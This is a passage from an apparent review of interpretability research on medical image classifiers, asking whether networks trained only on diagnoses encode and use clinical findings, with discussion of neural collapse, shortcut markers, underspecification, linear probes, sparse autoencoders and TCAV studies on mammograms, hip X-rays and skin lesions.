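Real networks rarely collapse completely. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), collapse is a matter of degree and starts before the network reaches perfect training accuracy. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that test images may not collapse even when training images do. It also describes settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance when researchers reused the network for another task. This result is relevant here because reading findings from a diagnostic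 network also means reusing it for another task.

The last layer is therefore a risky place to look for findings, although it is the most convenient. The raw pixels contain every visible finding, and later layers can only lose information about them. But a simple reader can't extract findings from pixels, because assembling a pattern such as "step in the cortex" takes many stages of processing. The best layer is probably one where the network has assembled the findings but not yet merged them, and training the same simple reader on each layer in turn is the way to find it. It also makes sense to train the reader on patients outside the classifier's training set, since the activations for the training images may have collapsed more.

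In the hip study, Gale and colleagues trained the sentence writer on images from the detector's own training set, where collapse should be strongest. The sentences still described the fractures well, so the activations can't have collapsed completely. One reason may be that the sentence writer used the more detailed map that precedes the final averaging.

### When a marker beats the findings

In the mammogram example the network at least has to detect both findings. A shortcut can remove most of the reason to learn them.

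Suppose that half of the images in a dataset show disease and that some marker in the images agrees with the label 95% of the time. Experts ignore the marker, rely on findings, and are right 90% of the time. A network that uses only the marker outperforms the experts without having learned anything about the disease. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to the disease, the network is right 50% of the time.

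A classifier trained only on diagnoses could learn to rely on cues other than the findings clinicians cite. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. Hip X-rays may also contain such cues. Networks trained for *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* could identify the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00.

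A better network would read both the marker and the findings. If the two make their mistakes independently, it is possible to work out how well each network performs:

| What the network reads | Accuracy | AUC | Accuracy with a random marker | AUC with a random marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings only | 90% | 0.90 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Marker only | 95% | 0.95 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Both, weighted ideally | 95% | 0.99 | 50% | 0.70 |

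Adding the findings to the marker raises the AUC from 0.95 to 0.99 but doesn't improve accuracy. When the two disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 that the marker is right, so the best answer always follows the marker. The findings only affect how confident the network should be in that answer.

Training does respond to confidence, so learning the findings still reduces the network's error. On the error measure above, using natural logarithms, the findings reduce the average error by 0.37 without the marker and by 0.08 with it, which is nearly four-fifths less. With limited data, a network might never learn the subtler findings because the gain is so small.

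The network in the last row of the table also poses a problem for testing the 2018 claim. It encodes and uses the findings, and a reader would recover them perfectly. But it still does no better than chance at a hospital where the marker is random, because its threshold is set for data in which the marker is reliable.

### Equally accurate networks can differ inside

The data favour the shortcut in the marker example, but D'Amour and colleagues focus on cases where the data don't favour one solution over another. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers from which training starts, then determine which network the engineers get.

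A simple model of an epidemic illustrates this. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. If the rate is 0.2 a day, $\beta$ could be 0.3 with $D = 10$, or 0.7 with $D = 2$. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, because those data determine only $\beta - 1/D$ and not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. But in the first case each patient initially infects three others, and in the second only 1.4, so the epidemics end up very different.

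Diagnostic labels can similarly leave open which finding a network learns. A displaced hip fracture usually breaks both the inner and outer edges of the femoral neck, so a network that checks only one edge will do about equally well on most patients, whichever edge it checks. The choice of edge matters only for an unusual patient, such as the one whose displaced fracture the hip detector missed.

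D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training ten networks, identical except for their random start, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks' AUCs varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set ($z = 2.47$, one-sided $p = 0.007$). Two of the networks were also nearly identical in how well their scores matched actual rates of disease on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different on the new one.

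The skin results are weaker. The accuracy of ten networks for classifying skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. For three of the four types with reported tests, sampling noise could easily explain the variation ($p$ from 0.29 to 0.54). Only the variation for type IV, with 798 cases, looked systematic ($p = 0.03$), and at least one of four tests would give a p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

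They also trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet. Each was right about 75.9% of the time, but pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images on average. Copies of a larger network with much more pre-training were right 86.2% of the time, and pairs disagreed on 6.4% of images. Some disagreement is inevitable when networks make mistakes, but disagreement fell faster than the error rate, from about two-thirds of that rate to under half. That fits the idea that bigger models and more data make networks more similar, although all copies of the larger network started from the same pre-trained weights.

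The retina and skin networks also shared a pre-trained starting point, so these experiments probably understate how much networks can differ. They also measure only the networks' answers. Two networks that behave differently on images from a new camera must differ internally, but both could still encode every finding and weigh them differently. Still, the results show that a network's contents can't be inferred from its test score. A second hip detector with an AUC of 0.994 might contain much less information that the sentence writer could use.

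### A good answer from a disordered network

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, go further and argue that ordinary training tends to produce disorder inside networks even when their output is perfect. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other had the same architecture, but the researchers started it from random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished picture.

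The researchers could see how each network builds the skull by drawing each unit's response as a picture. The bred network has symmetrical patterns from early on, and separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one of its weights might open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network's patterns are a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in the final layer, and changing its weights distorts the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call such a network fractured, because it handles one concept with several unrelated mechanisms, and entangled, because those mechanisms interfere with features they should not affect.

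A hip fracture detector might recognise displacement differently in dense and thin bone. A simple reader trained mostly on thin bone would then work well on average but fail on younger patients, who tend to have denser bone. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that two networks can agree on all observed data yet disagree once someone intervenes on their internals. Altering "displacement" inside two equally accurate detectors could therefore have quite different effects.

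The skull network is very different from a medical classifier, though, because it only had to reproduce one image. A classifier has to work on patients it hasn't seen, which should favour reusable mechanisms. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes a similar hypothesis, that ordinary training tends towards simple structures that usually generalise well. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might eventually unify the network, or might merely produce more disorder with fewer errors. They also consider whether the disorder is an artefact of looking at single units, and report that it persists when they look at combinations.

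The dog heads in *Zoom In* suggest that fracture and unity can coexist. Left-facing and right-facing heads have separate pathways, which looks like a fracture, but a few layers later the network has units for a head facing either way. One of Kumar and colleagues' own examples is similar. Other researchers trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it encoded the state of the board. Later work found that the network computes this readable board state with a messy collection of local rules of thumb, many for very specific positions. A classifier could likewise encode displacement legibly but compute it in ways that fail on rare patients.

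### Which findings to expect

How much a network gains from a finding depends on what else it has already detected. If $c$ stands for everything else that the network uses, a finding $f$ helps with the diagnosis $y$ only if

$$P(y \mid f, c) \neq P(y \mid c)$$

A network trained only on diagnoses is most likely to learn the findings that decide hard cases, such as a fine fracture line or a slight step in the cortex. To get those cases right, it must use these findings or something that carries the same evidence. It is less likely to learn findings that appear mostly in easy cases, because it can diagnose those cases in many other ways.

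The network is less likely to retain findings that only divide a class into subtypes. Displacement is evidence of a fracture, for example, but its degree only distinguishes subtypes, since a clearly broken bone is labeled "fracture" whether the displacement is moderate or severe. The network may still encode the degree, because a unit that responds to a step in the bone will probably respond more strongly to a larger one. But training on these labels doesn't reward preserving that information, and neural collapse tends to erase it. The same would apply to the exact position of a break along the femoral neck if a detector's labels didn't record it.

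Training is least likely to make a classifier encode findings that are irrelevant to the label, but few findings are truly irrelevant. A contraceptive coil on a pelvic X-ray has nothing to do with the hip, yet it suggests that the patient is a younger woman, who is less likely to have a broken hip. Whether the X-ray shows a left or a right hip is a better example, because the side is almost unrelated to whether the bone is broken. A reader might still recover the side easily, because the orientation of the bone affects many of the early patterns. The side is therefore a useful control. If a reader recovers it as well as it recovers displacement, its success with displacement is weak evidence that the fracture labels contributed to that success.

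## Can findings be located inside a classifier?

If a classifier trained on diagnoses does learn the findings that decide hard cases, researchers should be able to locate those findings inside it. They usually look at the images that most strongly activate a single unit, train a linear probe to read a named finding from the activations, or use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations as a longer list of features. With any of these methods, researchers can give a clinical name to something that isn't the finding, or to something the network could already detect before it was trained on medical images.

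### Looking at single units

In the best-known attempt, *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) took ResNet-152, already trained on ImageNet's photographs, and trained it further to classify patches of mammograms as normal, benign or malignant. The patches came from a public collection of 2,500 studies in which radiologists had outlined the lesions, and each patch's label depended on how much of a lesion it contained. The labels therefore recorded roughly where a lesion was and whether it was cancer, but not whether it was a mass or a calcification, or what its edge looked like.

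The network's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, too many for experts to review. Wu and colleagues ranked them by influence, which they defined as a unit's highest activation anywhere in the image multiplied by its weight for the class in question:

$$\text{influence}_{k,c} = w_{k,c}\,\max_{r} a_k(r)$$

Here $a_k(r)$ is the activation of unit $k$ in region $r$ of the image, and $w_{k,c}$ is the weight from the unit to class $c$. For each class they kept the twenty units most often influential. A radiologist and a medical physicist then looked at the patches that activated each of these 60 units most strongly, and described any phenomenon they recognised.

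At least one of the two experts named a medical phenomenon for 45 of the 60 units. These included spiculation, masses with smooth edges, vascular calcifications (harmless deposits along blood vessels) and the irregular calcifications typical of cancer. Smooth-edged masses and vascular calcifications are both usually benign, so separating them would have done little to help the network predict the labels, and a fully collapsed network would have merged them. The network kept this distinction, which radiologists make but the labels don't record, and that favours the 2018 claim.

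The count of 45 is weaker evidence than it seems. If the classifier works at all, a unit that pushes it strongly towards "malignant" must respond mostly to malignant patches, which usually show a mass or a calcification. Experts asked whether the patches show anything recognisable will therefore often say yes, even if the unit responds to a mixture of malignant findings. Wu and colleagues could have estimated this effect by mixing in random groups of malignant patches and counting how often the experts named those too. The experts also saw only the patches that drew the strongest responses, and a unit that responds most to spiculation may respond more weakly to many other things.

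The definition of influence also biases the ranking, because it uses each unit's maximum activation, whereas the network averages the activation over the image before computing the class score. Suppose the image has 49 regions and two units have the same weight. One has an activation of 10 in a single region and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.2. The other has an activation of 2 everywhere, so its average is 2. The ranking gives the first unit five times as much influence as the second, although the second adds about ten times as much to the class score. Compact patterns such as calcifications will therefore tend to rank above diffuse ones such as breast density, and the compact patterns are probably also easier to name.

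The network's AUCs were 0.838 for normal patches, 0.802 for benign and 0.872 for malignant. The malignant AUC was close to the best published result on these images (0.88), but no radiologist read the same patches, so nobody has shown that the network performed at expert level. If it fell short of experts, its units for spiculation would suggest that findings can appear without expert performance. Wu and colleagues also didn't compare the units with those of an untrained network, or with those of the same network before it was trained on mammograms. A unit for "masses with smooth edges" may have started out as a detector of round, pale objects in photographs.

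They compared the names experts gave to units with the radiologists' descriptions of the same mammograms. Their score averages the similarity between the words of two texts, treating words as similar if people use them in similar contexts. It was 0.627 for the most influential unit in each image and 0.533 for the top eight. These numbers are hard to interpret without the score for a unit's name and a different patient's report, because descriptions of mammograms share much of their vocabulary, and "benign" and "malignant" occur in very similar contexts.

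The same group's first study covers unclear units as well as clear ones. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (Wu, Peck and colleagues, 2018) examined 134 units from four networks. These networks had also started from ImageNet weights, and they reached AUCs from 0.863 to 0.893 on patches labelled only as cancer or not. The experts found units for spiculation, breast density and architectural distortion (breast tissue pulled out of shape, often without a visible mass). All three belong to BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for describing breast images and rating the risk of cancer. Other units mixed masses with calcifications, and some had no clear connection with cancer. One responded to the chest muscle behind the breast. The paper gives no counts for these groups, so the share of units that clearly match one finding is unknown.

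Both studies examine classifiers that were pretrained on photographs and then trained without findings or reports. This makes the studies closer to the original claim than most later work, which uses more powerful encoders trained with text.

### Letting a model name the units

Expert time limits how many units anyone can name by hand. Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, automated the naming with Mammo-CLIP, a report-trained model that can score how well any phrase fits a mammogram. Their procedure has three steps:

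- Mammo-CLIP scores every mammogram in a test collection against 763 concepts, of which 369 concern mammography and 394 are everyday words for materials, nature, objects and colours.
- For each unit in the network under study, the procedure records the average activation on every mammogram and picks out the 100 with the strongest response.
- The unit gets the name of the concept that fits those 100 mammograms best, after a correction for concepts that fit most mammograms.

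With $t$ for the concept and $D_k$ for the images that activate unit $k$ most, the similarity in the last step is

$$\text{sim}(t,k) = \log \mathbb{E}\left[p(t \mid D_k)\right] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

The second term is the correction. A concept counts as encoded in a layer if its similarity to the units reaches the layer's average. Some concepts will always reach this threshold, even in an untrained network, so a count of encoded concepts is meaningful only when compared with other counts.

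In Mammo-CLIP's own image encoder, 240 of the 369 mammography concepts (65%) passed, as did 58 of the 394 everyday words (15%). Few everyday words can describe a mammogram, so 15% is a rough estimate of how often the method matches a concept by accident. The difference is large enough that the encoder must contain a good deal of mammographic information, as one would expect after training on reports.

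The names are less reliable in detail. One unit's five best-matching concepts all contained the word "calcification", and its top images showed calcifications, but a radiologist could confirm only three of the five concepts. "Stable calcification" requires an earlier image for comparison, and secretory calcification did not appear in the images. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the match sometimes depends on a keyword. They also present a unit that seems to detect breast implants, with implants in four of its top five images. Half of the 84 images in that test showed implants, so a unit that responded at random would do at least as well about 18% of the time.

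They also compared Mammo-CLIP's encoder with one trained only on ImageNet, and found that the ImageNet encoder matched fewer mammography concepts. However, the main comparison also changed the model that does the naming. The ImageNet encoder's units were named using that encoder and a text model that had never learned to match images with words, so the units could have detected masses perfectly and still received arbitrary names.

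Another of their comparisons is more relevant to the 2018 claim because it shows how training on a label changes the findings in a network. They trained copies of the encoder further on four tasks. The copy that learned to detect suspicious calcifications (AUC 0.975) matched seven concepts for the form of calcifications, up from four before this training. Most of the new matches were benign forms, such as eggshell and rim-like calcifications, and the copy no longer matched amorphous calcification, a sign of malignancy. The copy that learned to classify breast density matched slightly fewer density concepts than before. Training on a label can therefore remove matches with relevant findings as well as add them, though the keyword problem makes such small changes uncertain. All four copies also started from an encoder trained on reports, so the findings they contain can't support a claim about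 training on diagnoses alone.

The automatic method's negative results are uncertain too. Six of the concepts it did not find in Mammo-CLIP's original encoder concerned architectural distortion. The experts in the 2018 study found a unit for that sign in a ResNet-152 trained only on cancer labels. Training on reports seems unlikely to have made the encoder represent the sign less well, so the automatic method may have failed to match it.

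### Reading a finding with a linear probe

A linear probe can pick up a finding that has no unit of its own. It takes the frozen activations $h$ for an image, multiplies each by a weight, and turns the sum into a probability that the finding is present:

$$P(\text{finding} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researcher fits only $w$ and $b$, using images labelled for the finding. Suppose a layer has two units, one for a step in the edge of the bone and one for a dark line, and the probe for displacement learns $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = -4$. A hip with activations $(3, 1)$ gives a sum of 2, which is an 88% probability of displacement. A hip with activations $(1, 1)$ gives a sum of $-2$, or 12%. The weights also give a concept vector, the direction in which "displaced" becomes more likely. Researchers can later use this vector to alter the activations.

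A probe on the hip detector's averaged activations would have 413 adjustable numbers, while the sentence writer has millions, so most of the processing must already have happened in the encoder.

The idea goes back at least to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which reports that the classes become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. Those classes are the labels the network was trained on, and the pattern may not hold for findings that later layers merge.

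A probe can score well on a finding without detecting it. Suppose a test set has 3,000 intact hips and 300 fractures, 200 of them displaced. A probe for displacement that detects only whether a hip is fractured ranks the displaced fractures above all 3,000 intact hips and level with the 100 undisplaced fractures. Its AUC is 3,050/3,100, or 0.98. Tested on the 300 fractures alone, the same probe would score 0.5. A high AUC is therefore little evidence that a probe detects a finding unless it was tested only among patients with the same diagnosis.

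### Did the encoder or the probe learn the task?

The most influential control comes from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. Probes predicted the part of speech from those numbers with about 97% accuracy. To test how much of this could come from memorising words, Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so "fracture" might get tag 17 wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

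| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger network do equally well on the real task, but the network can memorise almost anything, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Dropout, a common way of restraining such networks during training, did not reliably reduce memorisation, but using far fewer hidden units did.

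The control also changed which layer looked best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because individual words are easier to recognise in the first. Probing a diagnostic network layer by layer could have the same problem.

The control needs adapting for X-rays, because images don't recur as words do. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) describes a version that needs no repeated words. This version trains the probe on randomly shuffled labels and averages the results over ten repetitions. But if the test images come from new patients, no probe could predict the shuffled labels, so the result would always be chance. For mammograms, which show each breast from two angles, a researcher could instead give every breast a random label, train the probe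 on one view and test it on the other. The probe could then succeed only by recognising the breast.

Even then, success would partly reflect the encoder, because some encoders preserve the details that make a breast recognisable and others don't. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection for language models. Its own probing method reached 74% on the random tags, only 20 points below its result on the real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that using random labels doesn't guarantee that a probe's success comes entirely from the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes more cautiously that low selectivity doesn't establish where a probe's success comes from.

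A more useful test of the 2018 claim is to train the same probe on the diagnostic network, an untrained copy of it, and a network trained only on photographs, a comparison the hip study lacked. The untrained copy matters because even random weights produce units that respond differently to different images.

### How much does medical training add?

Several medical studies have run parts of this comparison. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a kidney was abnormal from each stage of a pre-trained CT encoder and of a version with random weights. The two encoders performed similarly at the shallowest stage, and the pre-trained encoder's lead was largest at the fourth of five stages, but its best AUC was only 0.605. Training the whole network on the kidney labels gave 0.840, although that version also received a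 segmentation mask, which may account for some of the gap. The pre-trained encoder therefore contained little information about kidney abnormality that a linear probe could use.

*Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI Contrast Dose* (2026) compares training on medical images and photographs more cleanly, because it uses the same architecture, ResNet-50, with both sets of weights. Linear probes worked better on features from the weights trained on radiology images, averaged over four tasks on the knee, breast and thyroid. But the tasks were diagnoses, so the result doesn't show that findings such as an irregular margin became easier to read from the features.

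A probe may fail because the finding isn't visible in the images. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) checks for this by training all the weights of a separate network on the same X-rays, to verify that the lesions can be detected. The frozen encoders in that study learned from images without diagnoses. Their loss of small lesions is a reason not to expect a general encoder to contain every finding, but it is weak evidence about a network trained to diagnose those lesions.

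*CheXseen* (2021) comes closer to the original question because it detects diseases using features from chest X-ray classifiers that were themselves trained to detect disease. The best features came from the next-to-last layer of the "Any Disease" model, which was trained with a very coarse label. A random forest trained on these features detected diseases outside a chosen set with an AUC of 0.879. The "All Diseases" model did about as well (0.875), so finer labels brought no clear benefit. But a random forest, which combines many decision trees, can compute far more than a linear probe, and this one was trained to detect diseases rather than their signs.

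None of these studies trains a network on diagnoses alone, probes it for findings and repeats the probe on an untrained copy. We therefore still don't know how much diagnosis training adds to the findings a probe can detect, although the experiment would require few resources.

*CANDOR* (2026) proposes a test that doesn't require training a probe. For an image with the finding, the test checks whether the nearest images, as measured by the encoder's activations, also have it. The comparison uses equal numbers of images with and without the finding, all taken in the same way, so an encoder that has learned nothing would be right half the time. The best encoder did better than that on every task in the study. The test is stricter than a probe in one respect, because an encoder can represent a finding as a clear direction in its activations and still fail if that direction has little effect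 on which images are close together. For example, if most of the 412 features in the hip detector varied with age and bone density, an X-ray's nearest neighbours would come from patients of similar age, even though a probe could read displacement well.

### Splitting activations into sparse features

Linear probes find only what the researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It tries to undo superposition, the spreading of features over shared units, by rewriting the activations $x$ as a much longer list of features $z$, most of which are zero for any one image, and then rebuilding the activations from that list:

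$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder does best when it rebuilds each image's activations from a few features. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied this version in *MedSAE* to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They expanded its 512 activations into 8,192 features, of which about 16 were active for a typical image. The features reproduced 98% of the variance in the activations, although 30% of all the features never became active.

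The penalty can merge findings that a doctor would separate. Suppose each feature's direction has length 1, and two findings with perpendicular directions in the activations are both present with strength 1. Using a separate feature for each finding gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points halfway between them can rebuild the same activations with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a penalty of about $1.4\lambda$. When two findings nearly always occur together, training therefore favours one merged feature. This may explain some of the features in MedCLIP, where four of the 21 best combine an enlarged heart with fluid or congestion in the lungs. The two often occur together in heart failure.

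Renzulli and colleagues named the features with MedGemma, a medical model that accepts images and text. The researchers showed MedGemma X-rays that strongly activated a feature, and it described what they had in common. They then gave it the description with an equal mix of activating and non-activating X-rays, and it picked the ones that matched. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was above 70% for 21 different descriptions, and the highest was 82%, for severe fluid in the lungs combined with trapped air. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the features, so the descriptions carry information about their features.

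The improvement over the original activations is less clear. Two of MedCLIP's 512 raw activations passed 70%, which is a higher rate than 21 of the 8,192 sparse features. The distribution of accuracies, which doesn't depend on the number of candidates, did favour the sparse features. They were only slightly more specific to particular diseases. The entropy of their correlations with disease labels was 2.25 bits, compared with 2.38 for the raw activations, which is roughly the difference between correlating equally with 4.8 labels and with 5.2. No clinician checked the features' names, and several mention tubes, central lines or cardiac devices, which are signs of treatment rather than disease. MedCLIP was also trained on reports that describe the findings, so it didn't learn them from images alone.

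Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, studied two encoders without using reports. BiomedParse is a biomedical model and DINOv3 a general one, and neither is a diagnostic classifier. They trained the autoencoders on 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. Instead of a penalty on strength, their version allows a fixed average number of active features per image. It also rebuilds the activations four times, each time from a longer portion of the list, and minimises the average error:

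$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\ell=1}^{4} \lVert x - \hat{x}_\ell \rVert_2^2$$

The first portion has to capture the coarse structure, and the later ones add detail.

The rebuilt activations explained up to 94.1% of the variance ($R^2$) in the originals, compared with up to 91.5% for an untrained copy of BiomedParse. An autoencoder can therefore compress meaningless activations nearly as well as meaningful ones, so a high $R^2$ is not evidence that the features mean anything.

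Wesp and colleagues also report that ten features recovered up to 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance in recognising anatomy. The full activations had an AUC of 0.907, so the ten features reached about 0.80 at best. But guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which would count as 55% recovery by the same ratio. Measured from chance, the ten features kept about 73% of the performance, which is still a lot for ten numbers compared with the original 1,536. The sparse features of the untrained copy, a kind of control that DeepMiner lacked, reached AUCs of only 0.61 to 0.65. This gap shows that training put anatomical information into the encoder that the architecture alone doesn't provide.

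MedGemma again supplied the names, for the 100 features per encoder with the most consistent anatomy. A second run of MedGemma was given the same images with five descriptions, and picked the right one for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, where guessing would give 20. This tests whether a description fits the images that produced it, but not whether the feature responds to other images of the same kind. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so the choice may often have been as easy as telling an abdomen from a knee.

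The named features describe the type of scan, its angle, the anatomy and the patient's demographics. The scans include no pathological cases, so the study can't show whether either encoder represents a finding. But DINOv3, the general-purpose model, had the more coherent features, which suggests that readable features don't require medical training, let alone training on diagnoses.

### A dataset that would allow the missing test

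The title of a study by Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, might suggest that findings had emerged unprompted in a network for breast ultrasound. In fact its training supplied them. A radiologist labelled each lesion for 15 BI-RADS findings, such as spiculated margins or a shadow behind the lesion. A language model that accepts images turned these labels into reports, and the network learned from three errors at once:

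$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \mu \mathcal{L}_{y} + \nu \mathcal{L}_{c}$$

The terms measure the network's errors in matching images to reports, predicting cancer and predicting the findings. The network reached an AUC of 0.942 on ultrasound and 0.840 on mammograms. Its ability to name findings is useful but is not evidence for the 2018 claim.

A more relevant comparison is with the same kind of network trained without the finding labels or the reports, which had an AUC of 0.935 on ultrasound. Adding the finding labels raised the AUC to 0.936, a difference well within the variation between runs. Accuracy alone can't show whether the network already had the useful information from those findings or could diagnose just as well without it.

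Researchers could use the main ultrasound dataset to test whether findings can be located inside a classifier. It has 1,875 images from 1,064 patients, with biopsy results and the 15 labelled findings. They could train a classifier on the biopsy results alone, freeze it and fit a linear probe for each finding. They could then repeat the probes on an untrained copy and on the encoder as it was before any ultrasound training. They would have to test benign and malignant lesions separately, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the diagnosis instead of the finding. The rarer findings might have too few examples for a firm answer.

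Some findings would make better tests than others. Harmanani and colleagues report that an encoder trained on images and captions from the web did worse on the brightness of a lesion's interior and the shadows behind it. Both depend on how ultrasound works and have no close counterpart in photographs. If a probe could read these findings from a classifier trained only on biopsy results, but not from the same encoder before that training, the classifier would most likely have learned them from the diagnoses.

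## Does the classifier use the findings it encodes?

If a probe can read spiculation or displacement from a classifier's activations, the classifier encodes that finding, but its diagnosis may depend on something else. Researchers can test this by calculating how the score would respond to a slight change in the encoded finding, by changing the activations and rerunning the rest of the network, or by changing the image itself. Changing the activations or the image gives better evidence than the calculation, but all three tests can mislead.

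### Why a readable finding may play no part

The hip detector averages 412 features and computes its score from the averages. If that last step is a weighted sum, as it is in most such networks, the score for averages $h$ is $u \cdot h + b$, where $u$ holds the 412 weights. Let $v$ be the concept vector for displacement, scaled to length 1. Moving the activations a distance $\alpha$ along $v$ changes the score by

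$$\alpha\,(u \cdot v)$$

The score therefore depends on only one direction, $u$, in the 412-dimensional feature space. If displacement varies along a direction perpendicular to $u$, a probe can read it perfectly even though it never changes the diagnosis. Unless neural collapse occurs, ordinary training does little to remove such information, because keeping it doesn't increase the error.

An effect of exactly zero is unlikely, though. Even a random direction in 412 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.05 in magnitude with $u$, so changing almost anything moves the score a little. To show that the network uses a finding, researchers have to show that changing the finding moves the score more than a change in an arbitrary direction does.

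Any test that relies on a concept vector can also make an unused finding look important. In the earlier two-unit example, the score depends only on the darkness of the fracture line, so $u = (0, 1)$. Displaced fractures tend to have darker lines, so if the displacement unit is noisy, a probe for displacement will do better by giving some weight to darkness. Its vector might be $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. The score then rises by 0.6 for each step of length 1 along $v$, although the displacement unit contributes nothing to it.

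### How sensitive is the score to a finding?

Before the last layer, a step along $v$ affects each image differently, because the layers that follow do more than add. Researchers therefore calculate the rate at which the score for a class changes as the activations start to move along $v$. For an image $x$ with activations $h(x)$ and class score $f$, this sensitivity is

$$S(x) = v \cdot \nabla f(h(x))$$

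The TCAV score (from "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images in the class with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in the class}}$$

If the melanoma score rises along the vector for "irregular streaks" in 150 of 200 melanoma images, the TCAV score is 0.75.

The TCAV score is the fraction of images in which a small increase in the finding would raise the class score. It doesn't measure the size of that rise, so it can be 1 even when the effect is tiny. A score of 0 can mean either that the finding lowers the class score in every image or that it has no effect. The sensitivity also describes only the effect of a very small change. For example, if the later layers respond to a break in the edge of the bone only when it exceeds 2 mm, the sensitivity is zero for a hip with a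 1 mm break, even though a 3 mm break would change the diagnosis.

*On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a network that sorts magnified photographs of skin into naevi (moles), melanomas and seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths). The network was one of seven that a Brazilian laboratory combined for a 2017 competition. The combined system had the best AUC for melanoma, 0.874, but it was ranked against other programs, not dermatologists.

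The researchers fitted linear classifiers for eleven findings on 823 images, and for a similar set of findings on a second dataset of 200. Half the images for each classifier showed the finding, so guessing would be right half the time. On the larger dataset, all eleven classifiers did significantly better than classifiers trained on random labels, though their accuracy was modest. On the smaller one, the accuracy of many was close to that of the random-label classifiers, and the researchers dropped any finding with an accuracy below 55% before calculating TCAV scores.

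The directions of the scores matched the textbooks. A typical pigment network (a regular grid of brown lines), regular streaks, and regular dots and globules favoured "naevus" and counted against "melanoma". The irregular versions favoured "melanoma" and counted against "naevus", as did a blue-whitish veil over the lesion and regression structures (pale or grey-blue areas). On the smaller dataset, asymmetry and three or more colours also favoured "melanoma". Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses these findings as dermatologists do.

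These results could also arise if the vectors represent melanoma in general rather than individual findings. In both datasets, the vectors came only from images of naevi and melanomas, and irregular findings are more common in melanomas. A linear classifier for "irregular streaks" could therefore reach a modest accuracy by detecting melanoma. Its vector would then raise the melanoma score whether or not the network can detect streaks. The comparison with random labels doesn't rule this out, because a direction that separates melanomas from naevi would beat random directions whichever of the eleven names it was given.

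The scores for seborrheic keratosis fit this explanation. Nearly all the findings that favoured melanoma also favoured this harmless growth, as one would expect if the vectors mostly pointed away from "naevus". Lucieri and colleagues offer another explanation, that these growths can themselves show network-like structures, dots and blue-grey areas. Fitting each vector on melanomas alone would help decide between the two explanations.

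### Well encoded but barely used

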